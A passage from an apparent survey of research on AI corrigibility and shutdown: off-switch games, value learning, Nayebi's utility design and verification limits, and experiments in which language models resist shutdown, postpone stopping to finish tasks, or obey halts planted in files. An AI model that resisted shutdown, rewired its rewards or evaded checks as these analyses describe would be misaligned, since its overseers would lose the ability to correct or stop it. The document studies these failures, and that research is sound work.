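so they would approve it. They would object only if they put the chance of a hazard above about 34%. Asking carries a penalty of 100, and the robot expects the operator to approve anyway. It therefore doesn't ask, and the stack falls.

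The outcome changes if the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator then learns of the danger from the request and stops the grab. The robot doesn't know how much this operator minds accidents, but asking is worthwhile if the probability that they would want to stop a dangerous grab is above 100/840, or about 12%. The operator's initial estimate of the hazard no longer matters. If the robot puts the probability at 50%, this arrangement is worth 96 more on average than never asking.

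Tong concludes that designers should make requests credible, for example by keeping them rare enough to be informative. This conflicts with the simplest safety rule, that the agent must ask every time. If the agent asks before every grab, the operator learns nothing from the requests and, by their own estimate, should approve them all.

The failure depends partly on the game's rules, which let the robot only act or ask. In the original off-switch game, the robot could also switch itself off, so a robot that expected serious harm could abandon the grab.

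If the game is repeated, the operator can learn from accidents. In the example, 90% of grabs from the bad rack topple the stack or drop the item, and none from a sound rack do, so one accident proves a hazard exists. The robot could instead ask immediately. The operator, who in this version reacts one round late, approves the first grab but knows about the hazard from then on. Asking immediately is better than never asking if the robot's probability that the operator would want to stop is above the earlier threshold divided by the discount factor. A discount factor of 0.9 raises the threshold from about 12% to 13%.

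### Agents that may not want to learn

The agents in these games reason perfectly. Neth objects to relying on the original game for a guarantee because a real agent may not value learning, and even one that does may not trust the human's answer.

The first objection concerns Good's theorem, which applies only to an agent that is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, uses a race between horses A and B to explain the theorem. A bet on the winner gains $1 and a bet on the loser loses $2. Each horse is equally likely to win, so it is best not to bet. However, A has a 3/4 chance if it rains, and B has a 3/4 chance if the sun shines. An agent that hears an accurate forecast can bet on the right horse and expect

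0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = $0.25.

Now suppose the agent thinks there is a probability x that it will update backwards and bet on the wrong horse. That bet is worth 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 2 = −$1.25. The forecast is therefore worth

0.25(1 − x) − 1.25x = 0.25 − 1.5x

which is negative if x is above 1/6. The agent would then do better to refuse the forecast, even though it is free and accurate. If a losing bet lost $2.98 instead of $2, a 1% chance of updating backwards would be enough.

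The agent refuses the forecast because it can't rule out making this mistake, even though it might never make it. Neth thinks this doubt is reasonable because updating is a physical process that can go wrong. People can't rule out a stroke that affects their reasoning, and a sophisticated machine would know that it can malfunction too.

Good's theorem can also fail for agents that don't maximise expected utility. In Lara Buchak's decision theory, an agent can give extra weight to the worst outcomes. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak describes cases where the risk of misleading evidence outweighs the likely benefit of looking for more. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, argue that if such caution is rational, avoiding evidence can even be commendable. Neth points out that many people dislike risk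 and ambiguity, and may want their AI systems to share this attitude.

Doubt about whether the agent updates correctly matters less if the human's answer takes effect automatically. An agent that stops whenever the human says "no" doesn't have to interpret the answer, so it can't misinterpret it. If it distrusts its own updating, it also has a reason to leave the decision to a reliable human. The doubt becomes a problem if the agent hears the answer and then decides for itself what to do.

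### Misleading answers

Neth's second objection is that an agent that must obey the answer has to consider whether the answer is right. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob believes that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, she approves 90% of the time, and the booking is then worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

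Now suppose Alice's answer is wrong with probability ε, whether or not she would like the hotel. Asking is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

which is less than 40 if ε is above about 1.2%. At 2%, Rob still has no objection to hearing her answer, but it would book the hotel whatever she said.

This is the same calculation as for the error-prone human in the original game. The threshold is low because Rob thinks a bad booking would do little harm. If the bad tenth of cases were worth −50 on average instead of −5, Rob would ask as long as Alice's error rate was below 11%.

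Neth's main point is that if Alice's answers can mislead, whether Rob defers depends on Rob's prior. The off-switch game was attractive because designers didn't have to write down a correct reward function, but a correct prior is presumably just as hard to specify. In an example Neth borrows from Russell, Rob has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If Rob's prior makes it confident that people won't mind, it may go ahead without asking.

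Designers could try to make Rob ignore the possibility of misleading answers. But people lie, deceive themselves and express themselves badly, so Rob would then have a poor model of human psychology and be less useful for tasks that involve people.

Neth presents this as a dilemma for anyone who wants to prove that an agent will defer. Assumptions strong enough to yield interesting guarantees may not hold for real agents, and weaker assumptions that cover more agents prove little. Neth allows that some assumptions may avoid both problems, though nobody has found any. The objection rules out an unconditional guarantee, but it does not show how often real agents would refuse to defer. Neth considers the risk substantial because misleading answers are common, and adds that a single refusal could do irreversible harm.

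### Bounded rationality and honest messages

Benavoli and colleagues examine some of the reasons an answer might mislead. In their signalling game, if the agent shares the human's goals and there is no random noise in the human's choices, the human gains nothing by lying about their preferences. With such noise, a misleading message can sometimes benefit the human in a single round. Benavoli and colleagues expect honesty to be best in the long run but leave the proof to later work.

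They also consider a human who can't distinguish between options of similar value. Suppose the current risotto recipe is worth 10 to the human, and they can't taste differences of 1 or less. An agent that knows their tastes exactly proposes a recipe worth 10.5. The human can't choose between the two, and the model slightly penalises deferring when this happens, so the agent does better by going ahead without asking. If the new recipe is worth 12, the human can tell it is better, and the agent loses nothing by asking.

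If people made random errors, as in the original game, this agent would have a reason to act alone whatever is at stake. But if they err only on close decisions, even a fully informed agent has no reason to bypass them on important ones. Many important decisions are hard to judge, however, and people can make large mistakes about them.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) extends this kind of model to the shutdown problem. The human's message now includes a command to shut down or carry on, and the agent can block or cause its own shutdown. This puts the off-switch game and the button problem of Soares and colleagues in one framework.

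### Does refining one's values help?

Good's theorem concerns learning about the world. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a similar theorem for an agent that is unsure about its own values. The agent learns about its values through what they call refinement. It takes an option it has considered only in broad terms, distinguishes ways of carrying it out, and works out how much it values each.

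In their example, an arborist and a baker both want the same rare orange. Suppose the arborist values "divide the orange" at 5. On reflection, the arborist realises that this is equally likely to mean getting the seeds, worth 8, or the rind, worth 2. The average is still 5, but the arborist can now ask for the seeds and gain 3. The baker wants the rind for its zest, so both are better off.

The theorem has two main conditions. The agent's current valuation of an option must equal the average valuation it expects to have after refining it. The agent must also think it possible that the refined options will differ in value. If u₁ and u₂ are the values of the two refined options, and q is the probability of the first given the original option, then

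E[max(u₁, u₂)] > E[q u₁ + (1 − q) u₂] = U₀

where U₀ is the option's current value. The larger of two different numbers is always greater than a weighted average of them, so the agent expects to gain by refining. If each refinement has a fixed cost and the expected gains shrink towards zero, the agent should stop when the next gain would be smaller than the cost.

This gives an agent a reason to pause and think before it acts on its current values. If its goal is to satisfy someone else's preferences, it may also have a reason to ask that person for more detail about what they want. But the theorem doesn't answer either of Neth's objections.

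First, the theorem measures the gain by the agent's refined valuation, so it assumes the agent can trust that valuation. In the horse race, an agent that updates backwards also believes, after updating, that its bet is worth $0.25, but the bet is really worth −$1.25. The condition on average valuations doesn't exclude this mistake. Before the forecast, a bet on horse A is worth −$0.50. Whether the agent updates correctly or backwards, it is equally likely to value that bet at $0.25 or −$1.25 afterwards, so the average is still −$0.50.

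Second, an agent that refines its values still makes the final decision itself, and refinement can make it less willing to defer. Suppose Rob realises it can book either a quiet room, worth 10 more to Alice than its original estimate, or a noisy one, worth 10 less. The two rooms' average value is still 40, so the condition holds. The quiet room is worth between 0 and 100, with an average of 50. Rob now thinks booking the quiet room can't leave Alice worse off, so it gains nothing by asking her. If there is any chance that she will say "no" by mistake, it does better to book without asking.

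## Limits on single rewards and on verification, 2025 to 2026

In the off-switch games, the agent waits for the human only if it expects to gain by waiting. Nayebi instead rewards the agent for waiting and gives this reward more weight than the reward for the task. This is meant to get around Nayebi's own proof that no single reward function meets all five shutdown conditions.

### The proof and the agents it covers

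Nayebi's proof concerns environments with a shutdown action (OFF), catastrophic states that score well, and an action (REWIRE) that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary one. It has three steps:

1. OFF is worth 0, so the agent doesn't choose it if carrying on is worth more than 0.
2. Suppose ordinary rewards are at most 1 per step, REWIRE raises them to 3, and the discount factor is 0.9. Ordinary work is then worth at most 10 and rewiring is worth 30, so the agent rewires itself whenever it can.
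3. Add a state with half the rewired reward, 1.5 per step, that the agent can reach only by passing through a catastrophe. No ordinary reward is as high, so the agent goes through the catastrophe.

Nayebi concludes that such an agent has an incentive to prevent shutdown and does not pursue the goal its designers intended. In a talk on the paper, Nayebi described the result as basically a formal version of the paperclip maximiser argument.

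The second step calculates the value of REWIRE from the rewards the agent will receive after the change. An agent that judges the future by its present reward function would reach a different conclusion. Once every action brings the same reward, its future self has no reason to keep working, so rewiring may be worth nothing under the present function. Holtman's car-factory agent judges changes by its present reward function.

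The other two steps apply to an agent with this outlook, but they show less. In the first step, nobody has asked the agent to stop, so it isn't resisting anyone by carrying on. Showing resistance would require adding a request to stop and a way for the agent to prevent it, as in the argument about fetching coffee. The third step shows that an agent with a faulty reward does harm. That is a reason to want an off switch, but it doesn't show that the agent would interfere with one. If REWIRE were available, an agent that counts rewired rewards wouldn't take the route through the catastrophe, because REWIRE gives 3 per step and that route gives 1.5.

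Nayebi's conclusion may still hold for agents that judge by their present goals, but it then has to rest on the older arguments about shutdown and goal changes.

### Five ranked utilities

The table lists Nayebi's five utilities, with example weights for a task utility between −1 and 1.

| Utility | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for the human, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off | 10 |
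| Switch access | 0 if the agent doesn't change the chance that the switch works, down to −1 if it does | 7 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, −1 otherwise | 6 |
| Low impact | 0 if the agent has no side effects, down to −1 | 5 |
| Task | −1 to 1 | 1 |

The impact score compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. It averages the changes in quantities the designer chooses, such as whether the power supply still works. The version published in February 2026 adds a check for changes to the agent's own utilities and weights.

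The aim is a lexicographic ranking, in which no gain in a lower goal outweighs any loss in a higher one. Finite weights can achieve this here because every score has a limit. An agent that waits scores at least 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2, while one that acts alone scores at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3. The agent therefore waits even if acting alone would bring the best possible task result and waiting the worst.

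In general, let α₁ to α₅ be the weights in order, B the largest possible task score, and c the size of the smallest non-zero impact penalty. The one-step theorem requires

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/c)α₅

The example meets these conditions if c is 0.5. Nayebi proves that when they are met, the best policy is to wait whenever possible, leave the switch alone, tell the truth, avoid side effects and, within these limits, do the task as well as possible.

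This agent doesn't need to be uncertain about anything in order to wait. It waits even if it knows exactly what the human wants, and even if the human often makes mistakes. In the file-deletion game, it asks even when its code is legacy.

Part of the result follows directly from the set-up, because the game's rules ensure that the human's "off" takes effect and the agent only has to give the human the chance to say it. The proof also assumes that the agent can always find a truthful message with no impact penalty, which may be impossible if the task itself has side effects.

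Splitting the reward into five parts does not by itself avoid the impossibility result. The five utilities still add up to one number, as Nayebi acknowledges. If an agent counted the rewards it would receive after REWIRE, it would rewire itself under this design too, because the new reward is more than twice as large as any ordinary total. The remedy works because it rewards waiting, limits the task score, and has the agent judge changes by its present utilities.

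Nayebi also shows that corrigibility does not guarantee a good outcome. If an action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and a careless human approves everything, a perfectly corrigible agent takes the action even though shutdown would be better. An agent that disables its off switch and then does something useful is beneficial but incorrigible. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent is beneficial on average if the human is vigilant and shutdown does no harm on average, as Carey and Everitt require.

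### What happens over many steps

Real agents learn their utilities imperfectly, so Nayebi also bounds the chance that an agent acts alone, lies or has side effects. In a single step, this chance is at most

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × utility error)

where the Δs are the margins by which waiting, honesty and low impact win. In the example they are 1, 5 and 0.5. With perfect planning and an error of 0.01 in the total utility, which runs from −29 to 17, the bound is about 13%.

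Over many steps, an agent might break a rule now to improve its later scores. Nayebi's proof allows for the worst case, in which following the rule once lowers the score at every later step by as much as possible. Each margin must therefore satisfy

Δ > 2Sγ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and S is α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The February 2026 version keeps this condition, and only very short-sighted agents can meet it. Scale the weights so that the smallest margin is 1. Even in the most favourable case, the weights for impact, truthfulness and switch access must then be at least 1 each, and the weight for deference at least 2. S is therefore at least 5, so 10γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, which means that γ must be below 1/11. Such an agent values a reward one step away at less than a tenth of its full value, and a reward two steps away at less than 1%.

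The appendix to the 2025 version puts the limit at 1/3 because it considers each margin separately, but raising one weight also raises S, which makes the other margins harder to meet. For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards. But if every reward lies between −K and K, following a rule gains at most 2K now and could lose up to 2Kγ/(1 − γ) later, so this method of proof still fails once γ reaches 1/2.

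The limit comes partly from crude bounds, but patient agents can have a real incentive to break the rules. Suppose the human is about to switch the agent off, but would let it carry on if it got past this step. On the natural reading of the definitions, an agent that is off earns nothing for deference. With the example weights, waiting earns 10 now and nothing later. Acting without asking earns −10 now, but the agent can then wait at every later step and earn 10 each time. If γ is 0.9, the total is −10 + 90 = 80. A one-off penalty of 12 for tampering with the switch and for its impact would still leave 68. Counting deference alone, the agent gains by acting without asking whenever γ is above 2/3. A designer could remove this incentive by continuing to give the deference reward after shutdown, much as utility indifference compensates an agent for stopping.

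Errors cause a further problem. The bound for T steps contains the factor

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)

This factor is large because late steps hardly affect a discounted total, so an agent can be close to optimal overall and still behave badly near the end. With γ = 0.4 and ten steps, the factor is about 6,400, but that γ is too high for the theorem to apply. With γ = 1/11, the factor is about 2.6 billion, so the theorem rules out nothing unless the errors are less than about one part in 2.6 billion. With no errors, an agent that meets the margin condition never breaks the rules.

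Two further parts of the theorem give weak guarantees. The first bounds the probability that a measure of lost control, which runs from 0 to 1, ever passes λ. If the agent breaks no rules, this probability is at most exp(−λ²/2T), where T is the number of steps. For λ = 0.9 and ten steps, the bound is 96%. The second guarantees that people will be better off than with immediate shutdown, but it never applies if there is any error, because it then requires an expected task score above the maximum possible. The fourth shutdown condition holds because every sub-agent the agent creates is assumed to inherit the same five utilities.

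### Infinitely large penalties

Nayebi's weights can be finite because the task score has a limit. Without one, a large enough task reward can outweigh any finite penalty for disobedience. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon make this point in terms of permissible actions in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. Expected-utility theory always permits the option with the highest expected utility, and if that option is evading shutdown, the theory requires the agent to take it.

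They first show that the agent's preference about shutdown must depend on what the human has asked for. Suppose shutting down always adds 5 to the agent's utility. An agent whose task adds only 3 then shuts down even when told to carry on. If shutting down always subtracts 5, the agent evades every command to stop. This reproduces Thornley's result that agents with such preferences will try to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed. The agent should value shutdown only when the human asks for it, but according to Benavoli and colleagues, this is hard to learn from examples of people's preferences.

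To make disobedience impermissible, Benavoli and colleagues make obedience infinitely more important than the task. Ordinary numbers can't represent this because of the Archimedean property, which means that enough small gains eventually add up to more than any finite loss. The researchers therefore use lexicographic utilities, which lack this property and rank options by obedience first and by the task only to break ties. They suggest that the same structure could give a language model's system prompt strict priority over its users' requests.

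An infinite penalty for disobedience has a disadvantage when obedience is a matter of probability. If the task can gain at most 2 and disobedience loses 100, an agent accepts an increase of up to 2 percentage points in its chance of disobeying in return for the full gain. With an infinite penalty, it accepts no increase. Suppose deleting some files has a one-in-a-trillion chance of making the agent miss a later command to stop, and doing nothing has no such chance. The agent does nothing, however useful the deletion would be. In practice, almost every action changes such probabilities slightly, so two actions rarely carry exactly the same risk, and the agent would seldom consider its task.

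Truthfulness has the same problem. Nayebi's agent gets the full score for saying nothing and loses it if it says anything false, even by mistake. If truthfulness had infinite priority over the task, the agent would say only what it was certain of. It could report its sensor's reading but not what the reading probably means, which the human may need to know.

A designer could tell the agent to ignore very small differences, but these may add up over many decisions. Small penalties cause a similar problem for finite weights. If the smallest impact penalty is 0.001 and B is 1, the weight for low impact must be more than 2,000 times the weight for the task. Nayebi suggests either rounding small penalties up to a minimum size, which makes the agent more cautious, or ignoring impacts below a set level, which allows small harms to accumulate.

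An infinite penalty for disobedience leaves two other incentives in place. If obeying "stop" and obeying "carry on" score equally, task reward decides between them, so the agent gains by preventing the human from saying "stop". It needs a separate rule against this, such as Nayebi's second utility. The patient agent that skips the human once would still do so if deference had infinite weight, because it gives up some deference now for more later.

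### Why no checker works for every program

Someone may also change an agent after its designers have finished with it. Nayebi shows that no program can decide whether an agent will ever violate corrigibility if it must work for every agent, including one that an attacker has rewritten. Such a program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, stopping if H predicts that D runs forever and running forever otherwise. H would be wrong about D either way, so no program can always give the right answer.

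No checker can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent ever has a chance of violating corrigibility. For any program P, we can build an agent that runs P internally, disables its off switch if P stops, and otherwise does nothing. This agent violates corrigibility if and only if P stops, so a checker that worked for every agent could be used to decide whether any program stops. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

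Nayebi extends the argument to checkers that can consult an oversight method such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. If the agents can consult the same method, the checker again cannot solve the halting problem for those agents.

This rules out a checker that gives a correct answer for every program, but it's still possible to prove that one particular design is safe, as Nayebi's one-step theorem and Holtman's proof do. A checker can also approve only the agents it can prove safe and reject the rest. Such a checker would reject some safe agents, including some that idle forever while running a program like P, but it would never approve a dangerous one. Designers who want a guarantee can therefore build agents that are easy to check. An attacker has no reason to do so, but the owner can refuse to run any altered agent that lacks a proof.

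The proof also assumes no time limit. Someone can confirm a violation by running the agent until one occurs, but if none has occurred yet, they can't conclude that none ever will.

### Testing over a limited number of steps

If the checker only has to consider the first H steps, it can in principle go through every possible run. Nayebi makes the stronger claim that a randomised test can quickly decide whether the probability of a violation within H steps is exactly zero. The test runs the agent many times in simulation, adds noise to protect private data, and calculates the share of runs with a violation. It declares the agent safe if this estimate is below 1/4.

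With enough runs, the test can distinguish an agent with no risk from one that fails half the time, but not from one with a small risk. An agent that disables its off switch in 10% of runs would almost always pass, although it is unsafe by Nayebi's definition. Lowering the threshold helps only up to a point. If an agent fails once in a million runs, a thousand runs have only a 0.1% chance of including a failure, and it takes about three million to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

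The difficulty extends beyond this test. Consider a logical formula with 100 variables, each of which can be true or false. An agent picks the values at random and disables its off switch if they make the formula true. Its risk is zero if and only if no choice of values makes the formula true. If exactly one choice does, the risk is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, which is too small for sampling to detect in practice. A fast test for zero risk would therefore also solve the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether any choice of values makes a given formula true. No known method for this problem is guaranteed to run in time that grows only as a fixed power of the formula's length. Nayebi's proof doesn't provide one, so it doesn't establish the claim as stated.

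Sampling can still give a useful upper limit on the risk of a violation. If 3,000 independent runs show no violation, the tester can be about 95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 per run. Whether that is low enough depends on how often people will use the agent, since a million runs at just under this risk would produce nearly a thousand violations. The limit also applies only to the environments and number of steps tested, so an agent that waits until step H + 1 to disable its switch will pass every H-step test.

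Nayebi adds that the test can be a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except whether the agent is safe. In the proof, however, the developer sends the tester nothing and the tester runs the agent alone. The tester must therefore already have the agent, so the proof doesn't show how a developer could keep it secret.

### Agreeing on many objectives

Nayebi's reason for choosing only five utilities comes from a separate result about how much people and AI systems must communicate to agree on what to value. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, considers N agents, some of them human, and M objectives. Each objective gives every state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, with high probability, any two of them expect nearly the same score on every objective. If ε is the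 largest difference allowed, then in the worst case they must exchange at least on the order of

M N² log(1/ε)

bits. This holds even if all the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it.

Nayebi takes this to show that encoding all human values is intractable. This follows from the formula only if M is enormous, for example if people need a separate objective for every possible state of the world. A thousand objectives need only 200 times as many bits as five, which computers could easily handle. The bound also describes the worst case, and real objectives may overlap enough to make agreement much easier.

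A stronger bound applies if each bit of a message can change the agents' beliefs only by a limited factor, and the agents first establish a shared prior by a particular method. They then need at least on the order of

M N² (Dν + log(1/ε))

bits, where D is the number of possible states and ν measures how far apart their priors are. D can be huge: 100 yes-or-no facts about the world already give 2¹⁰⁰ states. If the agents start with the same prior, ν is zero and this term disappears.

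Choosing five utilities keeps M small but doesn't reduce D. Whether a statement is true or an action has side effects can depend on almost anything in the world, so the utilities for truthfulness and side effects may be as hard to agree on as many human values. Nayebi also shows that agents with limited samples will miss some rare states with large losses. The paper therefore recommends concentrating oversight on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous.

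## What trained models do when told to stop, 2025 to 2026

The agents in the theorems have explicitly specified goals or priors. Large language models learn their behaviour from text and further training, and nobody can determine their goals by inspecting the trained model. Researchers have therefore started testing them by giving them tasks and telling them to stop partway through.

### Shutdown before the last problem

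Thorstad describes an experiment that Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish published in 2026. They gave thirteen models maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would run a script that shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

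The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the instruction made clear that shutdown came before the task, and in 2% when it put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

The high rates of resistance without an instruction are roughly what the argument about fetching coffee predicts. Shutdown would interrupt the models' task, and nobody had told them that stopping mattered more. Telling them so makes stopping worth more, and most of the resistance goes away.

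Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind ran a similar test in 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini. They told the models that shutdown took priority, and that the way to comply was to keep running the command. All three then complied every time. The second part of the instruction mattered because Gemini had sometimes done nothing, apparently believing this would let the shutdown go ahead. The models also complied when told that they would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. Thorstad treats this as giving the models a reason for the request. It is also a harder test, since a model that valued its own survival should resist most when it faces deletion.

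These results suggest that the unfinished task, rather than a wish to survive, caused the resistance. This is only partly reassuring, because the theorems describe agents that avoid shutdown in order to finish a task, and an instruction helps only if somebody thinks to give it.

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but gives four reasons not to infer that future models will resist when they are about to cause a catastrophe. Nothing in the experiment could have caused significant harm. It was a single study of a single task. Most of the resistance that remained after the instructions were made clearer came from Grok 4, which already had a reputation for unusually high safety risks. The DeepMind results show that even clearer instructions can eliminate this resistance. The point about Grok 4 is weaker than it looks, because o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often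 until they were told not to.

### Interrupting recorded work

*ShutdownMod* covers many more situations. It takes a recording of an agent at work, cuts it off at a random point, adds a shutdown request and prompts a model for the next reply. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature to confirm that the request came from the trusted operator. The test blocks any other command the model tries to run.

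The recordings come from SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix reported software bugs; Terminal-Bench 2, in which they do command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. The researchers took 50 tasks or sessions from each and tested six requests at ten interruption points, for a total of 63,000 trials across seven models. The requests were a plain "stop", an emergency halt from a human overseer, notices of a production incident, a scheduled shutdown and a cancelled task, and a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget, the amount of text it may process.

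The table shows how often each model postponed, refused or tried to carry on working.

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

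Across all seven models, the rates were 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4%. These rates do not count replies that registered no decision, such as empty or garbled ones, so the remaining replies were not all stops. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen stopped in 74% of trials and DeepSeek in 72%.

Some models refused even after the check had confirmed the request. On SWE-chat, models failed to comply with about 1.1% of the requests they had verified and 2.0% of the rest. Verified requests still accounted for 61% of the non-compliant replies there, because the models had checked 74% of all requests. The highest rate of non-compliance after verification was Qwen's 5.4% on SWE-chat. The models chose whether to check, so these figures don't show that checking made them more willing to stop.

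A separate model sorted the non-compliant replies by the reason they gave.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request looks suspicious | 8% | 39% | 21% |
| The task comes first | 12% | 22% | 26% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14% | 5% | 8% |
| Agrees to stop, but chooses "postpone" | 2% | 0% | 19% |
| Treats the request as a deadline | 4% | 1% | 1% |
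| No reason | 52% | 24% | 9% |
| Other | 8% | 9% | 17% |

Kimi once verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. It responded to a budget warning with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Some of the other failures look more like confusion than resistance. Qwen failed to comply with 18% of the plain "stop" requests on SWE-chat and accounted for nearly all such failures there. In almost half of them, the model accepted the order in its reply but selected the wrong option.

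DeepSeek's rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% in the first tenth of the recording to 6.1% in the last, and claims that the work was nearly done also became more common. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate fell from 22% to 3%, mostly because it stopped calling the requests suspicious.

### Real requests and planted ones

The researchers had earlier run the bug-fixing and command-line tests without a trusted operator, a signature or a way to check. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen stopped 53% of the time without the check and 74% with it, Kimi 71% and 94%, and Fable 5 77% and 94%. DeepSeek stopped more often without the check, 93% of the time instead of 72%. Stop rates are a fairer comparison than non-compliance rates because the earlier runs count every reply that isn't a stop as non-compliance. Counted that way, non-compliance was far higher for some models without the check, reaching 47.5% for Qwen, 29%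 for Kimi and 23% for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench.

Without the check, a request on Terminal-Bench is just extra text after the output of the last command. An attacker could put the same text there, so an agent has some reason to doubt it. To test cases where the doubt is justified, the researchers planted the overseer's emergency halt in files and database results that the agent read during its task, 32 times for each model. The agent should not stop in these cases. The table compares the planted requests with the real ones, all on Terminal-Bench without the check.

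| Model | Failed to stop, all six real requests | Failed to stop, real emergency halt only | Stopped for a planted halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7% | 0% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 4% | 0% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 0% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23% | 4% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 18% | 0 of 32 |

The models that obey real requests most reliably also tend to be the easiest to stop with a false one. An agent that ignores real requests is incorrigible, but if it obeys any text in a file, a stranger can switch it off. In the off-switch game, a planted request is like the lightning strike because it carries no information about whether the agent is doing harm.

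The trade-off looks much milder when real and planted halts have the same wording. Fable 5 obeyed 48 of 50 real emergency halts and only 1 of 32 planted ones, so it seems to have told them apart by where the text appeared. With so few trials, its true rate of obeying planted halts could be as high as about 16%.

A signature check should help with both mistakes, but the runs that had one included no planted requests. Models may also skip the check. GPT-5.6-Sol checked only 7% of the requests on Terminal-Bench and stopped for almost all of them, so it might also obey a forged request without checking it.

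*The Pushback Paradox* (Bühler, Exler and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same trade-off in a game about marshmallows. In one version, a model earns more by waiting and the user tells it to take a marshmallow now, so obeying shows that a user can exploit it. In the other, it earns more by taking a marshmallow now and the user tells it to wait, so obeying shows that a user can stop it. Seven of twelve models mostly obeyed both instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini mostly resisted both, and Opus often called the instruction a test or an attempt at manipulation.

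Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 appeared stoppable without being exploitable. However, both waited in all 40 of their trials, and a model that always waits in this game, whatever the user tells it, would get the same score. Bühler and colleagues did not run a version with no instruction, which would have shown whether the two models waited because of what the user told them.

A model can also notice a request and still not obey it. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, interrupted agents that were checking the health of a server. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, never stopped in 40 trials. They always mentioned the halt when it arrived as a message in the conversation and never when it appeared in a command's output, but they carried on either way. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time. A simple program outside the model that ended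 the session whenever it detected the halt signal worked in all 120 trials across six models. The program does not need the model's cooperation, but it would presumably also end the session in response to a planted signal unless it checked the sender.

### Capability and resistance

In the maths experiment, the most capable models resisted most. In *ShutdownMod* the pattern is closer to the reverse. With the check available, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol almost always complied, while Qwen, a much smaller model, had the highest failure rates on two of the three sets of recordings. *ShutdownMod* also reports results for 19 models given the plain "stop" request on SWE-bench, without the check. Qwen 3.5 9B failed to stop in 78% of trials and the larger Qwen 3.8 27B in 6%. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in 44% and Claude Opus 5 in 0%, while DeepSeek V4 Flash failed in 20% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 8%. Each figure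 comes from only 50 trials, and DeepSeek V4 Pro failed in 18% of another 50 with the same wording, so small differences mean little.

The two tests require different skills. To answer more maths problems after the warning, a model had to find a way round the shutdown script. A weak model might fail at this even if it tried, like the Atari player in Turner and Tadepalli's example that can't leave the first room. In *ShutdownMod*, a model resists by carrying on with its work. Complying takes more skill than resisting, because the model has to recognise the request and answer in the right format.

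The models also come from different developers and years. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol are newer than o3 and Grok 4, and their developers may have trained them more heavily to accept shutdown. Neither study separates the effect of capability from the effect of training, so their results can't be used to predict whether a trained willingness to stop would last in much more capable models.

### Decisions about the agent itself

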